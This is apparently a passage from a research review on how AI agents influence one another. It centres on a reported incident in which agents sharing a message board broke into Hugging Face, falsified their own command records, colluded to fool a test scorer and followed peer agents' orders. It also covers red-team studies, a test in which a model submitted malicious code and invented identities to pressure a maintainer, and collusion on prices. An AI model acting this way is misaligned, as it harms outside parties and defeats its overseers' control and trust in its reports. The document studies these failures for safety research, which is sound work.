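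Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), studied agents in a less controlled setting. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses in six agents that had email accounts, lasting memory files and access to shared chat channels. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a "constitution" stored in a document the researcher could edit, then later added harmful instructions to the document. Ash refused about half the time but eventually complied with each instruction after the researcher reworded it. Ash removed people from the chat server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

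Ash also shared the document with another agent and explained what it meant, although neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. Unsafe rules can therefore pass between agents as if they were ordinary helpful information. But the case includes no harmful act by the agent that received the rules, so it is evidence only that Ash passed them on.

Caution can spread as well. A researcher asked two other agents, Doug and Mira, to show and move files. Both ran on the same model, but Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later discussed the requests, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. Mira had already shown that it could do what the researcher asked, so this is a good example of a peer changing an agent's stated willingness. It is less certain whether Mira's behaviour changed. Shapira and colleagues could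 not find the new policy in its memory files, so the policy may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

Agreement between agents can also make them too confident. The sender of one email claimed to be Doug and Mira's real owner and said that someone had stolen the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly decided that the email was fraudulent, but they had checked by asking that same account. Each then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation.

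These cases show that agents can influence each other in several directions, but not how often they do, because Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses rather than measure their frequency. They also recorded failed attempts, including one to make an agent broadcast a malicious message to others.

### Retaliation between rivals

Peers can also provoke an agent into sabotage, as they did when Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program in different languages. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time. Some conflicts ended when one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up or all three agreed to a truce, and the rest were never settled.

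All the models began to sabotage their rivals. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some runs with the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and only later reversed this and made peace.

The truces suggest that this was retaliation more than imitation. An agent can imitate a tactic just because it has seen it, whereas retaliation also requires some harm to respond to. Agents often stopped fighting when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile, and many removed their malicious code and apologised. They had still seen the same sabotage, but they no longer had a reason to use it.

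Imitation may have played some part, since the victim of an attack also learns a method and has some reason to think the usual limits don't apply. To separate imitation from retaliation, researchers could have a fourth agent, with no stake in the program, watch the fight and then deal with an obstacle of its own. If it used sabotage more often than a similar agent that had not watched, retaliation could not explain the difference.

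### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

Much of the evidence from the Hugging Face attack consists of what agents wrote before they acted, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its action. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this by resampling: stopping a model partway through its reasoning and having it write the rest again many times, to measure how much a particular sentence affects what the model does next. In scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether they did. The remark "peers doing it" may have had just as little effect on the agent that wrote it.

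Written reasoning can still strongly affect which action a model chooses. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. Across 396 pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60–67% to the action that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13–17% to the action that had originally followed the prompt. The pattern held even when only about the first tenth of the reasoning was borrowed.

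The two findings are compatible, because a long passage of reasoning can influence a decision even if no single sentence in it makes much difference. "Peers doing it" is a short remark, so the blackmail result is the closer comparison. Testing whether the remark affected the agent's decision would require resampling its reasoning with and without the remark, but METR had no access to the model that drove most of the attack.

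There is some reason to take the agents' reasoning seriously. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which should reduce any pressure on them to write reasons that look good. Many of the reasons are unflattering. But analysis agents selected most of the quotations in METR's report, and OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others.

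The agents' silence about their peers is also weak evidence that peers did not influence them. *Thought Branches* found that a hint could gradually influence a model's overall reasoning, and so affect its answer, without the model ever mentioning the hint. The 79 agents in METR's sample that did not talk about helping peers may therefore still have responded to them. The agents' stated motives could overstate or understate the influence of peers, and only a comparison with similar agents that saw no peers attack could show which.

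## The case that peers change what an agent is able to do

Up to a fifth of the agents on the message board were already trying to get into Hugging Face before a peer posted a technique that worked. These agents didn't need persuading, so the post mainly improved their ability to get in.

In the strongest version of this view, peers increase what an agent can do, whatever its attitude, because it can start from their findings, run their tools and use the access they have gained. Anderson argues more cautiously that agents on the board used exploits others had shared and might have failed without them.

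Agents could achieve far more as a group if they share their progress. Suppose an attack has four steps, any attempt at a step has a 10% chance of working, and each agent has time for four attempts. An agent working alone finishes only if all four attempts work, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If 100 agents work separately, the chance that at least one finishes is about 1%. But if they can all build on a step as soon as anyone completes it, the group needs only four successes from the same 400 attempts and is almost certain to get them. No agent has become more willing to attack, and the total effort is the same. The example assumes that agents can use each other's successes and that their attempts fail independently, but agents running on the same model may all fail in the same way.

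### What agents passed on

The simplest kind of uplift is reusing a result that a peer has posted. The method for generating the test's flags spread this way. One agent suggested it within an hour of the first message on the board, and another later confirmed it against a real flag. From then on, any agent that read the board could use it.

Techniques seem to spread further when peers can run them straight away. According to METR, at least three agents found ways to falsify the record of their own commands before any such technique spread. One of them stopped running about 22 seconds later, probably because it had crashed its machine, and neither of the others seems to have posted ready-to-use code. The agent whose version spread had posted reusable code, and by the end of 9 July at least 30 agents had falsified part of their records. METR thinks posting the code in that form may explain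 why this version spread and the earlier ones didn't, though its reconstructed times could be wrong.

Agents also inherited notes. About ten hours after the board's founder posted its first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over its research and posted a compressed file of its notes. The notes showed that the founder had already inspected one piece of source code, so the newcomer skipped that job. The newcomer later became one of the board's main organisers.

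The handover probably saved the newcomer a lot of work, but it also passed on a mistaken claim from the board that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. The newcomer then organised hundreds of agents to get around this nonexistent check.

Notes can also omit the most important observations. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) points out that an agent leaves out observations whose importance it has not recognised, so its successor cannot combine them with its own. The paper recommends keeping the raw record for whoever writes the next summary. The message board partly did this by accident, because the original messages stayed there for anyone to read.

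However, inheriting everything can also limit progress. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, let a team of four agents work on a programming contest problem until it had almost stopped improving. Teams that then continued with their full history gained another 1.4% on average, while teams that kept only the best solution gained 9.2% at about 60% of the cost, although the gains varied widely over just three runs. A successor may therefore benefit more from a peer's working result than from the history behind it.

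Finally, the agents on the board divided up the work. The newcomer that had inherited the notes sent out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. The break-in began when the board's founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials, and four other agents took the main steps that followed.

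### Experiments that cost an agent its own task

An agent can discover some things only by putting its own run at risk. Agents on the board were trying to learn how the scorer worked, but the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. A lone agent cannot learn from the scoring, however capable it is or large its budget, because it is no longer running when the evidence appears. Launching thousands of separate agents would not help, since none of them could pass on what happened.

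The board gave agents a way around this. An agent could leave behind a small program that would watch for the scorer and report to the others. The first successful reports, on 9 July, showed only that something had read the flag. Many attempts failed the next day. Early on 11 July, an agent using suggestions and files from perhaps a dozen peers sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used that fragment to improve their own programs.

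METR calls these "self-risking experiments" because a malfunction could make an agent fail its task, and the agent gained nothing from the result. Other agents could also learn from failures. One agent volunteered to test a way of resetting its machine and never reported back. Its peers concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. If the agent had been working alone, no one would have learned from its crash.

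This kind of uplift still depends on attitude, because at least one agent has to be willing to take the risk. The agent that first proposed reporting on the scorer deleted its own program minutes before submitting, because it decided that the danger to its task outweighed the value of the information. The group could run these experiments only because other agents accepted the risk.

### What the group achieved

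METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that an agent of similar capability probably could not have reached alone, even if it ran for a very long time. The agents built altered versions of many of the programs they were supposed to attack, with flaws they could exploit. They extracted information about the scorer, developed increasingly powerful tools for falsifying records, and set up shared access to the internet. Towards the end, they also gained administrator rights over OpenAI's package store.

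Most of these were steps toward a goal that the group did not reach. The agents never managed to replace the real programs with the altered ones, and by 13 July they had found no way to change existing records and no general method of fooling the scorer. METR also cautions that it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were without further experiments, or how much of the coordination helped agents rather than distracting them.

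### Anthropic's search for software flaws

Anthropic made a more direct comparison in August 2026, when it gave 45 agents a shared forum and set them to hunt for flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Anthropic gave all of them the same instructions and asked them to review one another's findings. A separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic used its usual method, in which agents work separately and each searches a part of the code chosen in advance. These are the results for one of its most capable models, Mythos Preview:

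| Method | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| Agents with a forum, all flaws | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Agents with a forum, core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |

The agents with a forum found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents. But they could look anywhere, while the separate agents had instructions to search only the core directories of each project. Roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside those directories, and excluding them lowers the group's rate to about one and a half times that of the separate agents.

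Anthropic says the two methods then "seem comparable", which is reasonable given how rough the figures are. If flaws turn up at random, a method that found 21 in 6.5 million tokens could have a true rate of about 2 to 4.9 per million tokens. The group's adjusted rate is at the top of that range. But the adjustment removes the flaws the group found outside the core directories while keeping the tokens it spent finding them, so it may understate how well the group searched the core.

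Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. The two methods together found 275 different flaws, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary.

We can learn little about the forum's effect from this experiment, because the agents with a forum could also choose where to search. They built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but Anthropic says they did not rely directly on one another's work. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, also say it is unclear from the result whether communication made the search more efficient. A fairer test would also let the separate agents search anywhere.

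Sharing may also matter relatively little when agents hunt for flaws. Anderson points out that an agent working alone can find a flaw confined to one piece of code, whereas a real attack may require combining several findings. Many agents working at once can also do more before the defenders respond.

### Is it only more computing time?

The 1,200 agents on the message board used an enormous amount of computing time, which alone could explain some of their apparent gain in ability. If one agent has a small chance of solving a problem, at least one of a hundred may well solve it even if they never communicate. To show that sharing helps, researchers have to show that a group outperforms separate agents given the same total computing time.

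Groups often fail this test on questions that models answer by reasoning alone. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that take several linked steps when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group had beaten a single attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the group's lead disappeared when the single model could also make several attempts. Groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines that allowed several attempts or matched the group's budget.

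Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that in some conditions, messages between agents cannot add information. Let Y be the correct answer, S the evidence that all the agents have, X any further evidence that individual agents have, and H everything they write to one another. I(Y; X | S) is the amount that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows S. The result is that

if I(Y; X | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0.

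If the agents have no private evidence about the answer, their messages cannot contain any. Discussion may still help them think, but so would using the same number of tokens for separate attempts.

The proof assumes that agents get no feedback from outside, but each agent attacking a computer system sees how the system responds to what it tries, and soon knows things that its peers do not. A finding that is useless by itself can then be decisive when combined with others. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and want to know whether the total number of heads is odd. They can only guess from one or two of the tosses, but can work out the answer if they share all three.

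When agents do get feedback, the results for groups are much better. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared ten agents sharing a forum with the best of ten separate agents, all running on the same model for the same length of time. An automatic judge scored the solutions, on most tasks while the agents were still working. The average team won on eight of twelve tasks. Five of the twelve are shown here, with higher scores better throughout:

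| Task | Average team of ten | Best of ten separate agents | Best of 50 separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a mathematical proof | 23.2 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| Classifying points in a network | 79.0 | 69.1 | 76.8 |
| Speeding up a program for AI chips (KDA) | 13.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| Exploiting a browser flaw | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Speeding up a program for AI chips (Kimi-Linear) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

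Agents in teams had the same amount of time as separate agents but used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens. At the upper end, a team of ten would use as many tokens as 22 separate agents. This extra computing cannot explain the teams' lead on five of the twelve tasks, including the first three in the table, where the average team beat even the best of 50 separate agents.

The browser task most resembles a cyberattack, but its result is the least convincing. Teams led separate agents by 0.42 points on a 16-point scale, but there were only about ten teams and their scores varied a good deal, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With a more capable model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, separate agents stayed ahead until both methods reached the maximum score. This fits Anderson's suggestion that sharing matters less when the whole problem lies in one piece of software.

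Park and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a group can do what separate agents cannot. They tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Teams of five sharing a workspace completed 8.0% of the games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching the team's result took 33 separate agents, which used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team.

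One game accounted for much of the difference. Agents working alone failed to complete it in all 64 attempts, while teams of five completed it 65% of the time. With 64 failures, a lone agent's true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%. Even at that rate, the chance that at least one of ten separate agents would complete the game is at most 37%, and ten agents would use roughly as many tokens as a team of five. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves also did far worse than the team, so at least in this game, the team's advantage came from sharing.

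### Which tasks gain from sharing

Sharing seems to help most when agents can tell whether an intermediate step has worked and then build on it. In the puzzle games, completing a level was clear proof of progress. On command-line tasks with less reliable feedback, Park and colleagues found that two agents working together did no better than two working separately. Agents also need enough time to discover something worth sharing. When five agents split the number of moves normally given to one, they did worse than a single agent using all of those moves.

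Sharing also helps little when a task is very easy or almost impossible. On easy tasks, separate agents already come close to the best possible score. On the Kimi-Linear task, Wang and colleagues found that nearly every attempt scored zero, so agents had few successes to share. Tan and colleagues found mixed results even on tasks that suited sharing. Teams beat separate agents by 13% on one task at equal cost but did slightly worse on another.

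Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with one agent that assigned all the work, and these teams did worse than agents working separately on all three tasks tested. The other agents had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the agent in charge. The organisers on OpenAI's message board may therefore have helped less than their hundreds of assignments suggest, though agents there could still read one another's messages directly.

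Sometimes sharing saves time without reducing the total work. In an experiment described in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared records of their successes each needed 50 questions to reach the success rate that one agent reached after 500. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), four agents learning to make a robot prepare toast scored 92.2% after 4.9 hours, while a single agent scored 63.3% after 13.7 hours. The four agents spent more hours in total, but elapsed time may matter more to an attacker hoping to finish before anyone notices.

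Feedback may also explain why the Hugging Face agents succeeded in breaking into a server but failed to fool the scorer. When they attacked the server, they could see at once whether an attempt had worked, and they went from the first working technique to running their own commands in about eleven hours. They learned almost nothing from their attempts to fool the scorer, because each agent had stopped running by the time its score came in.

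## The case that the agents were already alike and already inclined

A sceptic can accept all of METR's findings about the message board and still doubt that the agents on it influenced one another much. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and given many of them impossible tasks. The ones most set on cheating ended up in the same place, and when a way into Hugging Face appeared, they took it. On this view, each agent would have done the same alone if it had found the same opening, and any readiness to follow other agents' orders came from training.

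### How agents found the board

According to METR, the agents that found the board usually had impossible tasks and were looking for another way to pass. They often thought of downloading a different version of the target software or finding instructions online, which led them to the package store. There they noticed signs of other agents, and then the messages. An agent that could solve its task as intended had much less reason to go there.

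The board's users were therefore not a fair sample. About 700 agents joined the attack, or 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched only 20,000. A sceptic need only assume that about one agent in 29 would attack an outside company when it was stuck and had a way in. Nobody knows how many of the others would have done the same, because most of them never found the board.

Some copies of a model can be more inclined to cheat than others, even though they all start with the same weights. The differences come only from their tasks, their budgets, chance, and what they have read and written so far. An agent that has spent hours working out how to cheat has much of that reasoning in its context when it finds the board, and the reasoning affects what it does next. Its inclination to cheat may have come from being stuck rather than from a lasting trait.

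METR's records can't show how much selection mattered, because they contain no comparison group. OpenAI assembled most of the transcripts by searching for the name of the folder that held the board, so the set leaves out agents that never came across the board. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To judge whether agents knew they were out of bounds, METR used small samples from this earlier set, which probably under-represents agents that saw the board and went back to their tasks.

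Anderson suggests that selection may also explain why there is no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group. An agent that was already cheating when it arrived had little reason to report the others.

### Copies that act alike

Once agents have found the same place, they may also act alike without influencing each other. Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance", meaning that they often do the same thing where different people would do many different things. The 18 agents out of 30 that chose the same branch name are an example, since they all started at the same moment. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. Over half built either a program that draws realistic images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned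 each other.

This similarity can cause damage without any bad intent. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic also tested agents in a pricing game in which three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, buyers choose the cheapest seller. If the wholesale price is 10 and everyone charges 14, a seller that charges 13.99 gets all the sales, so undercutting should push the price down to about 10. But agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny.

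As evidence that the agents were already alike, the pricing result is weaker than the branch names, because the agents could see each other's prices on a public listings board. That board was a shared channel, and an agent that matched a rival's price was responding to the rival.

The agents' similarity could explain why so many joined the Hugging Face attack within a few hours. When it starts to rain, people in a crowd open their umbrellas at about the same time without copying each other. Similarly, hundreds of copies could have read a post about a working technique and each decided to use it, whether or not any peer had joined. The post would still have caused them to attack, but because it gave them an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

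If copies tend to decide alike, a large number of them is also less informative than it looks. Statisticians use a simple formula for this. If there are n agents and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is r (0 if the decisions are unrelated, 1 if they always match), the group is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent decisions. For the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, a correlation of 0.1 would make them worth about ten independent agents, and a correlation of 0.5 would make them worth two. Nobody has measured the real correlation. But if it was substantial, a rerun of the same week could have produced a participation rate far from 90%.

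### Tracing the mailboxes

METR distinguished copying from parallel invention in one harmless case. By 9 July the board was crowded, and some agents began setting up personal mailboxes, which were folders where other agents could leave them messages. METR traced the first few mailboxes.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 21:13 | An agent makes a mailbox and announces it, but nobody ever uses it | Invention |
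| 10 July, about 02:00 | A second agent makes an inbox and asks others to reply there | Separate invention |
| 10 July, about 10:00 | Another inbox appears | Unclear |
| Seven minutes later | An agent inspects that inbox and makes one of its own | Copying |

Both inventors faced a main list of messages that had become too long. METR believes the second came up with the idea independently, because its reasoning described mailboxes as a new convention that it might introduce. It also chose a different name, "inbox" instead of "mailbox". In the clear case of copying, the transcript shows the agent looking at another's inbox just beforehand, and its reasoning refers to the new convention. METR's judgement depended on what each agent had read and how it explained the idea. With only the names and times of the folders, an investigator could easily have concluded that one agent invented the mailbox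 and the rest copied it.

The method could be wrong here, because the first agent had announced its mailbox on the board and the second could have read about it hours earlier without mentioning it. Copying also probably explains most of the later growth, since METR counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

Agents also invented the message board more than once that week. Some were already exchanging messages through another part of the package store about five hours before the main board's founder posted, and the founder did not know about them. When replies started to arrive, the founder concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. METR thinks the founder did not realise that its own message had inspired them. Copying can evidently be mistaken for independent invention, as well as the reverse.

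Mailboxes and message boards are fairly obvious solutions to a common problem, so we should expect copies of a model to come up with them independently. An unknown weakness in Hugging Face's servers is much less obvious. The mailbox case therefore supports the sceptic's account of how habits begin more than it supports the sceptic's account of how the technique for exploiting that weakness spread.

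### Obedience learned in training

Some agents may have joined the attack because they were following orders. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that "subagent training" was an important reason its agents deferred to one another. In this training, an orchestrator agent divides up a job, and the model learns to carry out the pieces it receives. A model trained this way might later treat a message from an unfamiliar agent as an assignment, even though that agent has no authority over it.

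Two details in METR's report fit this explanation. One agent that promised to risk its own run for an experiment reasoned that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that "We should obey collective." The agent that found the first working Hugging Face credentials planned to report back to a particular peer, so it was probably carrying out an assignment.

But obedience does not seem to explain why most of the agents joined. Only a quarter of the agents METR analysed from the peak hour had an assignment or division of labour among their motives. The agent that raised the alert about the new technique and organised the work had decided on its own to drop another project. Agents also ignored instructions, and one remarked that many others were violating a hold. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated when peers urged it to end its run for an experiment. It agreed after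 reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero, which looks more like calculation than deference.

Training could have had a broader effect that these examples would miss. An agent that has learned to serve a group may take on the group's goal without waiting for an assignment. Anderson thinks it is important to learn how readily agents will abandon their own task for one that a group gives them. Anderson also wants to know whether Anthropic, whose agents have coordinated without permission too, trains its models in a similar way. Anderson would be less worried if subagent training were the main cause than if models had learned coordination as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks.

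### A second group on a volunteer wiki

Another group of agents, apparently also OpenAI's, had started using a message board weeks before the attack. In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues described about 18,000 of its posts in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The agents had to look up answers on the web within strict time limits, and were supposed to have read-only access. They found a way to post on a little-used, volunteer-run German wiki, where they shared answers, pooled research about their test and exchanged ways around their restrictions.

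Von Arx and colleagues think this group was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If so, its behavior is good evidence for a shared inclination. These agents' first known attempt to edit a public wiki was on 11 May, one day before an agent in a different setting left the first note in OpenAI's package store. The two groups had different tasks and used different sites, so a common tendency, perhaps from similar training, is a more natural explanation than contact between them.

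One coincidence could easily be mistaken for copying. On 19 June, an agent on the wiki noticed that an administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name starting "ZZZ" to delay its deletion. Agents on the July board also started messages with "zz", but they did so to put them at the top, because the tool they used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order.

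The wiki also contains a case in which a tactic appears to have spread from one agent to another. On 20 June, an agent posted a way around the network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. If that report is true, tactics can pass between agents within minutes. But both agents were already breaking the ban on writing to the internet, so the second may have needed only the information. Von Arx and colleagues could see the posts but not the agents' reasoning, which makes it harder to tell what the second agent would have done alone.

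### Mythos 5 in the UK test

The best evidence that agents may not need peers to attack outsiders comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' safety filters off. In ten of those runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

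Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts at 21% of the model's 43 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, was responsible for the other run, out of 35 attempts (3%). The difference suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, even on the same challenge.

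Other agents played some part. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and material it had left there. Later agents found and used these. But UK AISI says that most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. It blames the agent's persistence, a hard and sometimes misconfigured task, open internet access and the lack of a specific instruction against such behaviour, and does not list influence from peers as a cause.

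*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published in October, reconstructs the worst case. The researchers summarised the run up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, so that the model could resume from there in a simulation. They then added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued the attack in every run, even after 16 such additions. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Yet when they asked the model directly, about four additions were usually enough for it to say that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds.

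Mythos 5 also made its own excuses. It often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, for instance because the project contained instructions for an AI coding tool, even though many human programmers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured letting the model continue. An agent that can justify an attack this easily has little need of a peer's example.

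This reconstruction began when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, so it shows how hard the model was to stop but not what made it start. The additions also concerned the maintainer and the internet, not other agents.

### Whether peers were needed

A second experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues comes closer to showing what agents do alone. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting from a summary of failed attempts, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

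| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

One or two failed attempts were evidently enough to lead some of these models to use risky tactics, even without the influence of a group. The low rates are harder to interpret because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its rate might also differ in a real system.

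The models also had different reasons for holding back. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. In one run, Mythos 5 got stuck because it couldn't set up an email address or a GitHub account. An account left by a peer would remove that obstacle without making the agent any more willing, and agents in the July incident found and used such accounts. Mythos 5 seems not to have needed peers to set an example, though their tools could have helped it.

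Agents do not always attack outsiders when they can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude models might have reached the internet. The search found three cases of a model breaking into a real outside system, and Anthropic later found a fourth that it had missed. The inclination to attack seems to depend heavily on the model and the situation, and it may appear far more often when a model faces a hard challenge with open internet access.

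The Hugging Face records also suggest that the model mattered. The transcripts of agents that encountered the board include 1,074 from OpenAI's research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates that Sol accounted for about 5% of the 700 attackers, or 35 agents. That would mean roughly 30% of the Sol agents joined, compared with about 60% of the others. The estimate is rough, and the Sol agents may have had smaller budgets or run at different times. But if the gap is real, agents with access to the same posts responded very differently depending on their model.

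The same figure can also support the other side. About 30% of Sol agents joined the attack, but Sol attacked in only 7% of the simulated challenges it faced alone. The board may have caused the gap by changing what the agents were willing or able to do, or the agents that found it may have been unusually intent on cheating. The two tests differ too much to establish either explanation.

### What selection and sameness leave unexplained

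Selection explains who was on the board better than it explains what they did on 11 July. The 533 agents already there had brought their inclinations with them, but a fixed inclination alone cannot explain why hundreds dropped other work that morning, within hours of a post about a technique that worked.

A sceptic can reply that the agents were ready to attack and only lacked a way in. This is plausible, but even if it is true, the post made them able to do something they could not do before. The only open question is whether their peers also made them more willing.

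Agents that are alike can still influence each other, and their similarity may make that influence stronger. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. The founder's first request for help was a few cryptic words, yet other agents quickly worked out how to reply. METR suggests that they could fill in the gaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. For the same reason, a technique that suits one copy will often suit the others, and the same argument may persuade many of them.

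Even if no agent influenced another, as the sceptic argues, similar agents could all fail at once. Anderson describes how something in a shared environment, such as a company's codebase or a popular website, could lead every agent that encounters it to misbehave. Keeping the agents from talking to each other would not prevent this. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring the agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because a copy of the agents' own model could react to the same trigger in the same way.

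## Does seeing a peer do it make an agent more willing?

The Hugging Face records have no comparison group, so the best evidence on willingness comes from controlled experiments that several research teams ran in 2025 and 2026. Some models broke rules far more often after seeing a peer do so, while others never did. But in most of the experiments, the peer also gave the agent useful information, such as a method or a sign that nobody would object.

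### Games against a malicious player

Chang and colleagues looked for misalignment contagion in games that reward selfishness. In their basic version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn three points each, but a player who betrays a cooperating partner earns five and the partner earns none. Three agents played each game for five rounds, exchanging short messages in every round before choosing whether to cooperate with each opponent.

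Before and after the game, one of the agents answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. Four were antisocial: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, a belief that the ends justify the means, and a willingness to manipulate people to reach a goal. The score for each trait was the percentage of answers that fit it.

The instructions for this agent simply called it a competitive game player. In the comparison games, both opponents had the same instructions. In the mixed games, one opponent was also told to value cooperation and honesty, and the other to win by any means, including lying. The table gives the average change in the four antisocial scores, in percentage points. The last two columns show two attempts to prevent the drift.

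| Model | Ordinary opponents | Mixed opponents | Mixed, instructions repeated | Mixed, traits reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

Llama's drift more than tripled when it faced mixed opponents, and its agreeableness score fell by 32 points, compared with 17 against ordinary opponents. DeepSeek drifted too, but more than half of its change also appeared in the comparison games, so competition itself seems to have caused much of it. The other two models hardly responded to the malicious player.

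A model may pay less attention to its original instructions as a conversation gets longer, so Chang and colleagues tried repeating them before every turn. This made the average drift worse in all four models. They argue that a model's usual behaviour includes traits, such as agreeableness, that its instructions don't mention. The wording may also have mattered, because the repeated text told the agent it was a competitive player. A reminder to be honest might have worked better.

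Their proposed remedy, "steering with implicit traits", states the missing traits explicitly. Before the game, the researchers give the model the questionnaire and pick out every trait on which it scores above 85%. Before each turn, they tell the model that it adheres to statements expressing those traits, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect". This needs no access to the model's weights. It did better than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 comparisons, although Llama still drifted on two of the four antisocial traits.

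The remedy seems to need constant use. When the researchers inserted the reminders on only about a quarter of turns, Llama and DeepSeek drifted as much as they did without them, though those runs covered only the prisoner's dilemma. The reminders came from the same collection of statements as the questionnaire, so they may have improved the agent's answers more than its behavior.

That problem affects the whole experiment, because the scores measure what a model says about itself. The experiment also can't separate imitation from retaliation, since the malicious opponent may have betrayed the agent during the game.

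### Being graded, and knowing one's teammates

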